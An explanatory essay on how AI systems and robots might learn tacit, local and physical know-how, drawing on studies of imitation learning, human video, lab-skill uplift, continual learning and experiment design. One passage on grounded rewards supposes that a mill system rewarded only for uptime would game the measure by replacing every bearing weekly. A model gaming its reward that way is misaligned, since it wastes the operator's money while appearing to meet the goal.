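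People who were born blind also learn about appearance without seeing it. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, asked 20 of them to sort 30 animals. Their groupings correlated with those of sighted people at 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for skin texture and 0.35 for colour. They seem to have worked out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is, for example that a bat has a mammal's fur and a bird's shape. This does not work for colour, since knowing that a polar bear is a bear would suggest the wrong colour. If they had relied on remembered descriptions, they should have done best on colour, which sighted people found easiest to put into words.

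A model that has only text can make similar inferences. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked people how many colours various objects were likely to have. A book of fairy tales should have more than an instruction manual, for example, because bright colours appeal to children. Sighted people's estimates correlated with those of other sighted people at 0.72, compared with 0.59 for blind people and 0.50 for a text-only version of GPT-4.

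These studies measure knowledge about the physical world, not physical skill. A model could correctly rate "swing" as a word about arms without being able to hit a ball. A robot can learn from text what a wrench is for and which way to turn it, but it also needs to learn how to move.

### How a robot learns from demonstrations

The usual way to teach a robot a movement is to have a person operate it by remote control, which is called teleoperation. Many times a second, a computer records what the robot's cameras show and what the operator makes the robot do. A neural network called a policy then learns to predict the operator's action, a, from the observation, o, at each moment t. Training adjusts the policy, π, to make this sum as large as possible:

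log π(a₁ | o₁) + log π(a₂ | o₂) + log π(a₃ | o₃) + …

Here π(a | o) is the probability that the policy assigns to action a after observation o. A language model learns to predict the next token in much the same way. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) used Libero, a standard collection of 130 tasks with 50 successful human demonstrations of each.

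Small errors matter more for a robot than for a network that labels photographs, because each action affects what the robot observes next. Suppose a task takes 600 steps and a gripper begins a tenth of a millimetre off course. If each step makes the error 1% larger, the gripper finishes about 39 millimetres off. On the way, it reaches positions that no skilled operator got into, so the demonstrations don't show how to recover.

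*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a policy that learns only from an expert can make errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even when small disturbances die away on their own and both the expert and the policy act smoothly and predictably. The proof leaves open some ways to avoid the problem, such as more complicated policies or demonstrations that cover a wider range of situations. For example, an operator might deliberately put the gripper in a bad position and record the recovery.

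Most current robots also use action chunking, in which the policy predicts a sequence of movements from one observation and the robot carries out several before taking another. This reduces the build-up of errors, but Lazzati and colleagues found another reason it works. In the Libero recordings, an operator's movement was easier to predict from the camera image ten steps earlier than from the current one. People take time to react, so a policy that acts on slightly old observations copies them better. The recordings contained this delay, though the operators probably could not have said how long it was.

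Policies can also learn shortcuts. Xie and Alanwar trained one on scenes in which only the spoken or written instruction indicated the task, and it carried out the instructed task in 97% of trials. When the layout of the objects had always indicated the task during training, the same kind of policy ignored a changed instruction every time. Another robot model followed the changed instruction in 28% of trials.

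### What a video leaves out

Collecting demonstrations by teleoperation is slow, whereas people already film themselves cooking, sewing and mending things. But a video of an engineer tightening a bolt shows only how far the wrench turns, not how hard she pushes, what she feels through the handle or what signals her muscles receive. That missing information matters because a bolt at the right tension may look exactly like one that is about to snap.

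One way to make up for the missing motor commands is to track a person's hands with software and treat their movement as the action. Dyna Robotics did this for its robot model Dyna-2. According to *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, the company tracked hands in three dimensions and derived actions from wrist position and signs of grasping.

*RynnVLA-Latent* (2026) describes another method, which compares video frames a fraction of a second apart and summarises the change between them in a short code, without needing to find the hands. A policy learns to predict these codes from 30,100 hours of video of people, robots and simulations. Further training must then connect the codes to the motors of a particular robot.

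A network can also learn what actions do to objects by learning to predict what comes next in a video. For example, a cup pushed near the rim tends to tip over, whoever pushes it. *DreamDojo* (2026) trained a model of this kind on 44,000 hours of video filmed from people's point of view.

These methods recover movement much better than force. Video contains some clues to force, such as how far a sponge flattens, but a steel bolt hardly changes shape when tightened. Developers would do better to measure force directly. Mechanics already do this with torque wrenches, which show how hard they are turning, and a mill could record the readings while its engineer worked. The robot would also need its own force sensor to use those readings.

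Some robots could not reproduce a person's movements even from a perfect record of them. For example, a robot with a two-fingered gripper cannot copy someone who rolls a nut between thumb and two fingers. *EgoStudy* (2026) cites evidence that differences between human and robot movement can limit what a robot learns, even when the hand tracking is accurate.

### The 100,000-year data gap

The roboticist Ken Goldberg, of the University of California, Berkeley, thinks general-purpose robots will take a long time because they have so little to learn from. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the data behind a large model of text and images. Xie and Alanwar give a typical reading speed of 238 words a minute. For text alone, that would come to:

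100,000 years × 526,000 minutes × 238 words ≈ 12.5 trillion words.

This is about half of DeepSeek's training text, so the estimate is reasonable. The largest teleoperation dataset that Goldberg knew of contained about one year of recordings and took almost a year to make. At that rate, collecting 100,000 years of data would take 100,000 years. Goldberg told The Robot Report in *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) that eight hours of an operator's work produces only eight hours of data.

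Goldberg doubted that simulation or online video could fill the gap. Simulation works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but badly for handling objects, because tiny surface irregularities affect friction and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. He estimated that YouTube held about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people using their hands, but thought software could not extract those movements precisely enough.

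Companies have since collected far more than one year of data. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports 270,000 hours of recordings from homes, warehouses and workplaces, under the heading "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". The company's next model, described in Generalist AI's *GEN-1*, used half a million hours. Dyna Robotics trained Dyna-2 on over a million hours of video from people's own point of view. Public collections are much smaller, as the figures in *OpenWAM* (2026) show. The table converts all of these to years of continuous recording:

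| Data | Hours | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Open X-Embodiment, public robot recordings | 1,911 | 0.2 |
| AgiBot World Beta, public robot recordings | 2,976 | 0.3 |
| InternData-A1, simulated robots | 7,434 | 0.8 |
| GEN-1, real-world recordings | 500,000 | 57 |
| Dyna-2, video of people | 1,000,000 | 114 |
| Goldberg's comparison with text and images | 877,000,000 | 100,000 |

Dyna-2's collection is still about a thousandth of Goldberg's figure, but many people can record at the same time. About 440,000 people wearing cameras at work for 2,000 hours each could film 100,000 years of activity in one year. At $10 an hour, their wages would come to roughly $9 billion, so the obstacle is money rather than time. Teleoperation would cost more, because each operator also needs a robot.

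Robots may not need 100,000 years of data. A robot that packs boxes doesn't need the range of knowledge in a language model's training text, which covers law, history and thousands of other subjects. A four-year-old can use a spoon and stack blocks after 16,000 waking hours, by LeCun's count, which is less than two years of continuous experience. But children also have a sense of touch and whatever abilities they inherit, and Goldberg thinks today's robots may need even more data than language models.

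Goldberg proposes putting robots to work early and letting them collect data on the job. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, used conventional engineering as well as machine learning to build robots that sort packages. In four years they sorted over 100 million packages and recorded 22 years of data. That is far more than the public collections contain, though nearly all of it shows one kind of work. The robots still drop a package a few times an hour and need a person's help, but they show that robots can do useful physical work before anyone has collected 100,000 years of data. Goldberg accepts Sutton's view that general learning methods will win eventually, and disagrees mainly with people who expect this to happen soon. He told The Robot Report that humanoid robots would not be performing surgery or working as butlers within ten years.

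### What robots have learned from human video

Dyna-2 provides the largest test so far of whether video of people helps robots. According to *ZEGO* (2026), Dyna's researchers increased the amount of video from 1,000 hours to a million while keeping the later robot training the same. The average score on 14 physical tasks rose from 20% to 53%. The rise to between 80 and 90% reported in some news coverage was for a single manufacturing task.

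A thousandfold increase in video therefore added 33 percentage points, or 11 for every tenfold increase. If that trend continued, Goldberg's 100,000 years of video would bring the score to about 85%. It may not continue, and developers can improve robots with more practice or better sensors. But the calculation suggests that making robots reliable with video alone would take a very large amount of it.

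Smaller experiments support the finding that video helps. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) held the robot data fixed and increased the human video from nothing to 7,831 hours in four steps. The robot's success rate on four tasks requiring dexterity rose at every step. The researchers also kept the amount of training the same, so extra computing does not explain the improvement. However, they ran only 20 trials of each task.

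Human video can be more useful than recordings of robots. In *Learning from Failure* (2026), robots succeeded in 85.3% of trials when their models had first learned from video of people, and in 61.3% when the models had learned from the same amount of teleoperation data. Without any human video, the figure was 52.0%. The human video may have helped more because it showed many more kinds of objects and rooms. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) reports that the variety of human video matters as well as the number of hours.

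These results count against Goldberg's claim that movements taken from video are too imprecise to help. The tracking is still imprecise, but robots learn from it, perhaps because they get the general movement from video and the exact one from later practice. In all these experiments, the robot also learned from robot data, and the video only reduced how much of that data it needed.

### Whether a model can teach hand skill to people

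A language model might also help people acquire physical skills by explaining what to do. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. All could use the internet, including videos, and about half, chosen at random, could also use leading language models. Nobody taught them the techniques, and they could attempt each task as often as they liked.

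The models made no clear difference to whether people completed the main series of tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did, compared with five of the 76 without. Success was so rare in both groups that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. On the task of keeping a cell culture alive, 69% of those with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the models' favour about 6% of the time.

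Other results also suggested that the models helped a little. People who had them were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that having a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no benefit and even some harm.

The models helped novices much more when they only had to answer questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The comparison with the laboratory study is rough because the people and tasks were different. Lack of hand skill also doesn't explain all of the difficulty in the laboratory, since the models sometimes gave wrong factual advice that beginners could not recognize. The models date from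 mid-2025, and later ones may make fewer such mistakes.

Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching someone may convey things such as sterile technique, or what healthy cells look like, better than text does. Participants with access to language models could upload photographs of their work and ask about them, but 40% never did.

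More than half of the novices without a language model succeeded at the cell-culture task, using written instructions, videos of strangers and repeated practice. The researchers had expected the task to be hard without a teacher, because people traditionally learn such techniques from a mentor.

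## Whether AI can learn local and new knowledge on the job

Those novices could manage without a teacher because strangers had published instructions and videos for the same technique. Nobody outside the mill has documented how its pump sticks in damp weather, so an AI system has to learn about it by asking the engineer, searching the mill's records or spending time running the machines. If nobody yet knows how fast a new grade of paper can run without tearing, someone has to test it.

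### Patel's saxophone pupil

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Sutton, spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with his show. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he rated them five out of ten at tidying transcripts, picking clips and co-writing essays. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked, but the models did not improve with practice.

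Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A pupil makes one attempt, and at her first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next pupil reads the notes, tries to play Charlie Parker and fails too, so the teacher improves the notes for a third. Nobody learns to play this way, however good the notes become. Patel thinks users of language models are in the teacher's position, because they can rewrite the instructions but the model stays the same.

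He found that models improved within a session. After he had rewritten a few paragraphs of an essay, the model's suggestions for the next one could be good, but it lost what it had learned about his taste when the session ended. He concluded that if AI progress stopped in 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. After that he expected very rapid change, because copies of a model could pool what each had learned in a different job.

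The saxophone comparison fits the mill engineer's ear better than it fits Patel's tasks. Nobody learns to play the saxophone from written notes, but an editor's work on a transcript is all text, and notes can include examples as well as advice. Patel could have given a model fifty rough transcripts with his editors' finished versions. It might then have picked up preferences he had never stated, much as GPT-4o inferred a method from 320 tutoring exchanges.

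Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a different objection in a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay. He thought people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly how reinforcement learning works. He thought machines were worse at this because they judged their own work less reliably and learned less from each attempt, but that they were improving at both. He guessed that extra training on examples, with a little reinforcement learning, would have solved Patel's editing problems, and that no company had yet turned this into a feature that was easy to use.

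### Long contexts, notes and further training

The simplest way to stop a model from losing what it learned last week is to give it the whole record again. A model's context is all the text it can process at once, including the user's instructions and the session so far. Suppose that a context holds a million tokens. At four characters to a token and five to a word, that comes to:

1,000,000 × 4 / 5 = 800,000 words.

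The mill engineer would take about 83 hours to say that much, so the context could hold two working weeks of her talk. A whole career of her talk would fill it about 960 times. Rereading is cheap, though. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million tokens of input, and 20 cents per million for reusing tokens that the company's computers have already processed and stored.

When the record is too long, the model can write notes to a file and read them at the start of the next session. Users write such files too. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found that 26.6% of people who used Codex, OpenAI's tool for handing work to AI agents, used "skills", which let them share instructions for complicated jobs. A note that the pump sticks in damp weather is enough to tell a new mechanic about the problem, and it would work equally well for a model.

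Notes fail when they leave out something that later matters. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, often undid an improvement they had worked hard on together, because its summary of the session omitted the reason for it. The mill might have a note to grease one bearing every Monday. If the note doesn't give the summer heat as the reason, the model will go on doing it in January. Keeping the full record and searching it would avoid some of these mistakes, but not if nobody stated the reason.

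Further training changes the model's weights, so it can teach a model things that notes cannot, such as the sound of a worn bearing. The mill could train a small add-on, like the ones that Schulman and colleagues tested, on recordings of the engineer's decisions. But one workplace may supply few examples, and training on a narrow set of new ones can make a network worse at other things. This problem is called catastrophic forgetting, and developers often mix in older data to reduce it. Mistakes are also harder to undo than in a file of notes, because a wrong lesson may be spread over millions of weights instead of written in a line that anyone can delete.

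Pooling also creates a problem because if an AI company trains one set of weights on data from every paper mill, each mill's rivals benefit from what its engineer knows. A separate add-on for each mill would keep that knowledge private, but would lose the shared learning that Patel expected to be so powerful. Better algorithms do not solve this problem, which is the one Lee raised about private knowledge.

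Forecasts of when models will learn smoothly on the job differ widely. A forecaster who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast of very fast progress, replied to Patel that developers might get there gradually by adding a round of training every week, and later every day, with more and more data from real work. He gave a 50% chance of flexible learning by the end of 2028. According to NUS News, the National University of Singapore's news site, Sutton thinks that most existing reinforcement learning algorithms still cannot learn continually and that superintelligent agents will take several decades.

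### Asking and recording the staff

Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, built a language-model agent that works out what a company's data table means by questioning employees. The agent starts with the table's name, its column names and a chart of who reports to whom. It begins with junior staff, so as not to bother their bosses, and repeats four steps:

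1. Ask a question about the table.
2. Use the reply to rewrite its description of the table.
3. Score the description from 0 to 10, list the gaps and suggest improvements.
4. Decide whether to continue with the same person or try another.

If someone mentions a colleague who may know more, the agent goes to that colleague next.

The researchers ran 864 simulations with invented companies of various shapes and sizes. In each, one employee began with all the facts, which then spread through the company like a disease. People became less likely to pass on a fact as time went by, according to the formula:

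β(t) = β₀e^(−γt).

Here β₀ is the initial rate of passing on a fact, and γ sets how fast that rate falls. If γ were 0.1 per day, the rate would halve about once a week. By the time the agent arrived, the facts were scattered among different people. It recovered complete knowledge of the table 94.9% of the time, and could do so without reaching the only specialist.

The employees, however, were also language models. Each already had its facts in words and had no reason to hide them, whereas real staff forget things, get busy and protect their positions. Zuin and colleagues call the facts tacit, but what a column in a table means is at most relational tacit knowledge. The simulations therefore show that an agent can find the right person and notice gaps in a description, but not that it could get a mechanic to explain a sound.

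AI companies also pay for expertise. Data firms hire lawyers, doctors and bankers to write tasks based on their own work, with criteria for marking the answers. The mill engineer might describe a machine that stopped twice on a wet day and ask what to check first. Her criteria could include asking about the weather, inspecting the pump and not ordering a new motor. With 20 criteria, each attempt yields up to 20 bits of information, compared with one bit from a single pass-or-fail mark. If another program can do the marking, a model can make thousands of attempts without taking up more of her time.

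She will probably leave out some criteria, just as the surgeons left out some of their decisions. She may notice an omission when she reads a bad answer that meets every listed criterion, so it helps to have her check some of the marking. But a data firm wants tasks that will improve a model for many customers and has little reason to pay for facts about one pump, so the mill would have to pay for those itself.

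An employer can avoid interviews by recording its staff's screens, clicks and keystrokes. The recordings capture details that office workers would not think to mention, such as the order in which a clerk opens documents or which figures she checks twice. But they miss the phone call that explained why a figure was wrong, and they contain little about mostly manual jobs.

Workers have good reasons to object. The software may pick up passwords and private messages, managers could use the recordings to judge performance, and employees may be training their own replacements for no extra pay. An employer that ignores these objections may also get worse data. Workers who resent being recorded can follow the official procedure while recorded and keep their useful shortcuts private, much as one of the laser scientists held back details from visitors.

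### Why AlphaGo Zero needed no human games

A machine can sometimes do without people's knowledge because it can practise. AlphaGo Zero, the go program that DeepMind announced in 2017, never trained on a human game. Its network took a board position and produced a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who would win. The program then improved by repeating these steps:

1. It explored many possible continuations from the current position, concentrating on moves that the network rated highly.
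2. It used the results to choose a move, which was usually better than the network's first choice.
3. When the game ended, it applied the rules of go to determine the winner.
4. The training procedure adjusted the weights so that the network would better predict both the moves chosen in this way and the winner.

A better network made the next search better, which gave the network better moves to learn from. In about three days, the program played 4.9 million games against itself. A person playing one game an hour without sleeping would need about 560 years to play that many.

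This worked because go has exact rules and is easy for a computer to practice. The computer can calculate the position after any move without a physical board, tell for certain who won, and lose a million games without doing any harm. Mathematics is similar when a program can check the proofs. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people. It then generated a hundred million more by trying out steps in a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems have since proved theorems that no person had been able to prove.

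A paper mill has no such rules. Engineers could build a simulator of the mill, but it would contain only what they already knew or had measured. If none of them knows that the pump sticks in damp weather, the simulated pump won't stick, and a system won't learn about the problem however long it practises on the simulator.

### Learning from experience in the world

Silver and Sutton accept much of this objection. David Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and he and Sutton agree that programs of that kind never moved from simulations with exact scores to the open-ended problems of real life. They argue that AI systems should learn directly from the world over months or years, instead of in short conversations from which they retain nothing.

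The score would come from the consequences of the system's actions rather than from an expert's opinion. Silver and Sutton call such scores *grounded rewards*. For example, people could eat a cake and report whether it was good, instead of an expert reading the recipe and guessing. A system that learns only from the expert's guesses cannot discover a good recipe that the expert wrongly expects to fail. Silver and Sutton's other examples include exam results for a system that teaches languages, and resting heart rate and hours of sleep for one that gives health advice.

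One measurement is rarely a good goal by itself. If the mill rewarded a system only for hours without a stoppage, the system might replace every bearing each week. A better reward might be:

reward = $500 × hours running − cost of parts.

Silver and Sutton suggest letting people's reactions adjust such a formula. If the manager complained about the bill for bearings, the system would give more weight to the cost of parts. A little human guidance could then direct a lot of learning from the machines. The system could also learn to predict the consequences of its actions, correct those predictions as results came in and use them to plan. It would in effect build the missing simulator from experience, and the simulator would eventually include the pump if the system had a humidity sensor.

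They also argue that a system trained only on human reasoning from 300 years ago would have explained physics in Newton's terms, and could not have discovered where he was wrong however long it thought about the same texts. Discovering that took observations and experiments. This is a strong argument that new science needs new data, though a system does not have to collect all of that data itself. Swanson, for example, connected fish oil with Raynaud's syndrome using results that other people had already published.

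Silver has since left to test the idea in an extreme form. His company, Ineffable Intelligence, trains agents with no human data, according to its investor Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. A system for the mill would have less reason to exclude human data, because it makes no sense to let it break a hundred bearings to learn something the engineer could tell it.

### Fifty rounds a year

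An AI that learns from real-world results has to wait for them. Silver and Sutton give the example of new drugs, which need trials that take time, and suggest that such delays may act as a "natural brake" on how fast AI improves itself.

Suppose the mill wants to find the highest speed at which a new grade of paper will run for a week without tearing. Each test takes a week, so with holidays the mill can do about 50 a year. If each test only shows whether the paper tore, a year's results contain at most 50 bits of information. The engineer could say that much in four seconds if she knew the answers. An AI that thought a million times faster would still have to wait a week for each test.

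But a good choice of tests can achieve a lot in 50 rounds. Say that the machine has 1,024 speed settings. Testing the middle one rules out half of them, the next test rules out half of the rest, and ten weeks are enough to find the answer. With more machines, the mill can test several speeds at once. Testing k speeds divides the remaining range into k + 1 parts, so the number of weeks needed to search N settings is about:

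log N / log(k + 1).

| Machines | Weeks | Tests in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 |
| 31 | 2 | 62 |
| 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 |

Extra machines therefore help less and less. When tests run side by side instead of in successive weeks, nobody can use the results of one to plan the next. Testing on many machines also assumes that they all behave alike. If the mill has one old machine with its own quirks, tests on a thousand newer ones elsewhere will not reveal its limit.

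The delay varies greatly between fields. A programmer can test a change in seconds, a paper mill may need a week and a drug trial can take years. Better instruments can shorten the wait. At the mill, a sensor that measured the strain on the paper might show after an hour that it was going to tear.

### How well models choose experiments

If the number of rounds is fixed, success depends on how much the experimenter learns from each. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with 24 human experts on eight AI research problems, such as choosing data for training a language model. The problems were new, and the researchers kept them private, so nobody could have published the solutions. The model or person under test only designed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate AI agent wrote all the code, which kept programming skill out of the comparison. Each attempt could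 use one graphics processor for up to 40 hours and run one experiment at a time.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt at each problem. For example, if the best expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score, the model would need about 17. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model was probably ahead, but the size of its lead is uncertain. The experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The researchers paid them to read up on the subject first but did not let them use AI to plan experiments. An attempt by the model cost about a thirtieth as much as one by an expert.

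If the same advantage held at the mill, the model would learn in 22 weeks what an expert would learn in 50. That is very uncertain, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems for their quick feedback and easily checked results. They also found that the leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the models' final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months.

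Even so, this is direct evidence against the idea that AI can know only what people have told it. The models learned about unfamiliar problems by experimenting, and the best models needed fewer experimental hours than skilled people.

### Freelance projects and OpenAI's research

AI agents have also improved quickly at paid work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often they complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with 17.9% for the previous version and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

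Hugh-Jones expected AI to master jobs slowly, one after another, and a sixteenfold rise in about a year does not look like that. The rise is weaker evidence about Patel's argument, because freelancers usually come from outside and work from a brief in which the client has already written down much of the necessary local knowledge. A better test of Patel's claim would be whether an agent's tenth project for the same client was better than its first.

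OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) comes closer to everyday work, since it covers agents that OpenAI's own researchers use. The table shows the estimated share of research tasks that these agents completed without human help, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026):

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
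| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded in 79% of cases when they watched training runs for problems, but only 25% when they wrote the code that runs finished models for users. That code has to fit the company's existing systems, so a lack of local knowledge may explain some of the gap, though the two jobs differ in many other ways. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents. If they learned to hand over only suitable ones, success rates would rise even if the agents had not improved.

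### Choosing what to find out

Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problem for their models, but researchers usually have to choose their own. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than he had, but mostly failed to come up with better questions.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of the research but did much worse on specific approaches. But the score measures how well a model predicts what people will do, so a brilliant proposal that nobody else thought of would count as a failure.

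Good judgement is hard to measure because experts disagree about it. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, using experienced researchers' preferences as the right answers. Anthropic estimates that another researcher would agree with those answers only 77% of the time. Proofs are much easier to mark, so developers can train a model on millions of them, but not on millions of reliable verdicts about which question deserves a year's work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026).

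Much local knowledge starts with a question that nobody assigned. Nobody had asked the mill's engineer to study how weather affects pumps. She began to wonder about it because she had freed the same pump several times and noticed that it was raining again.
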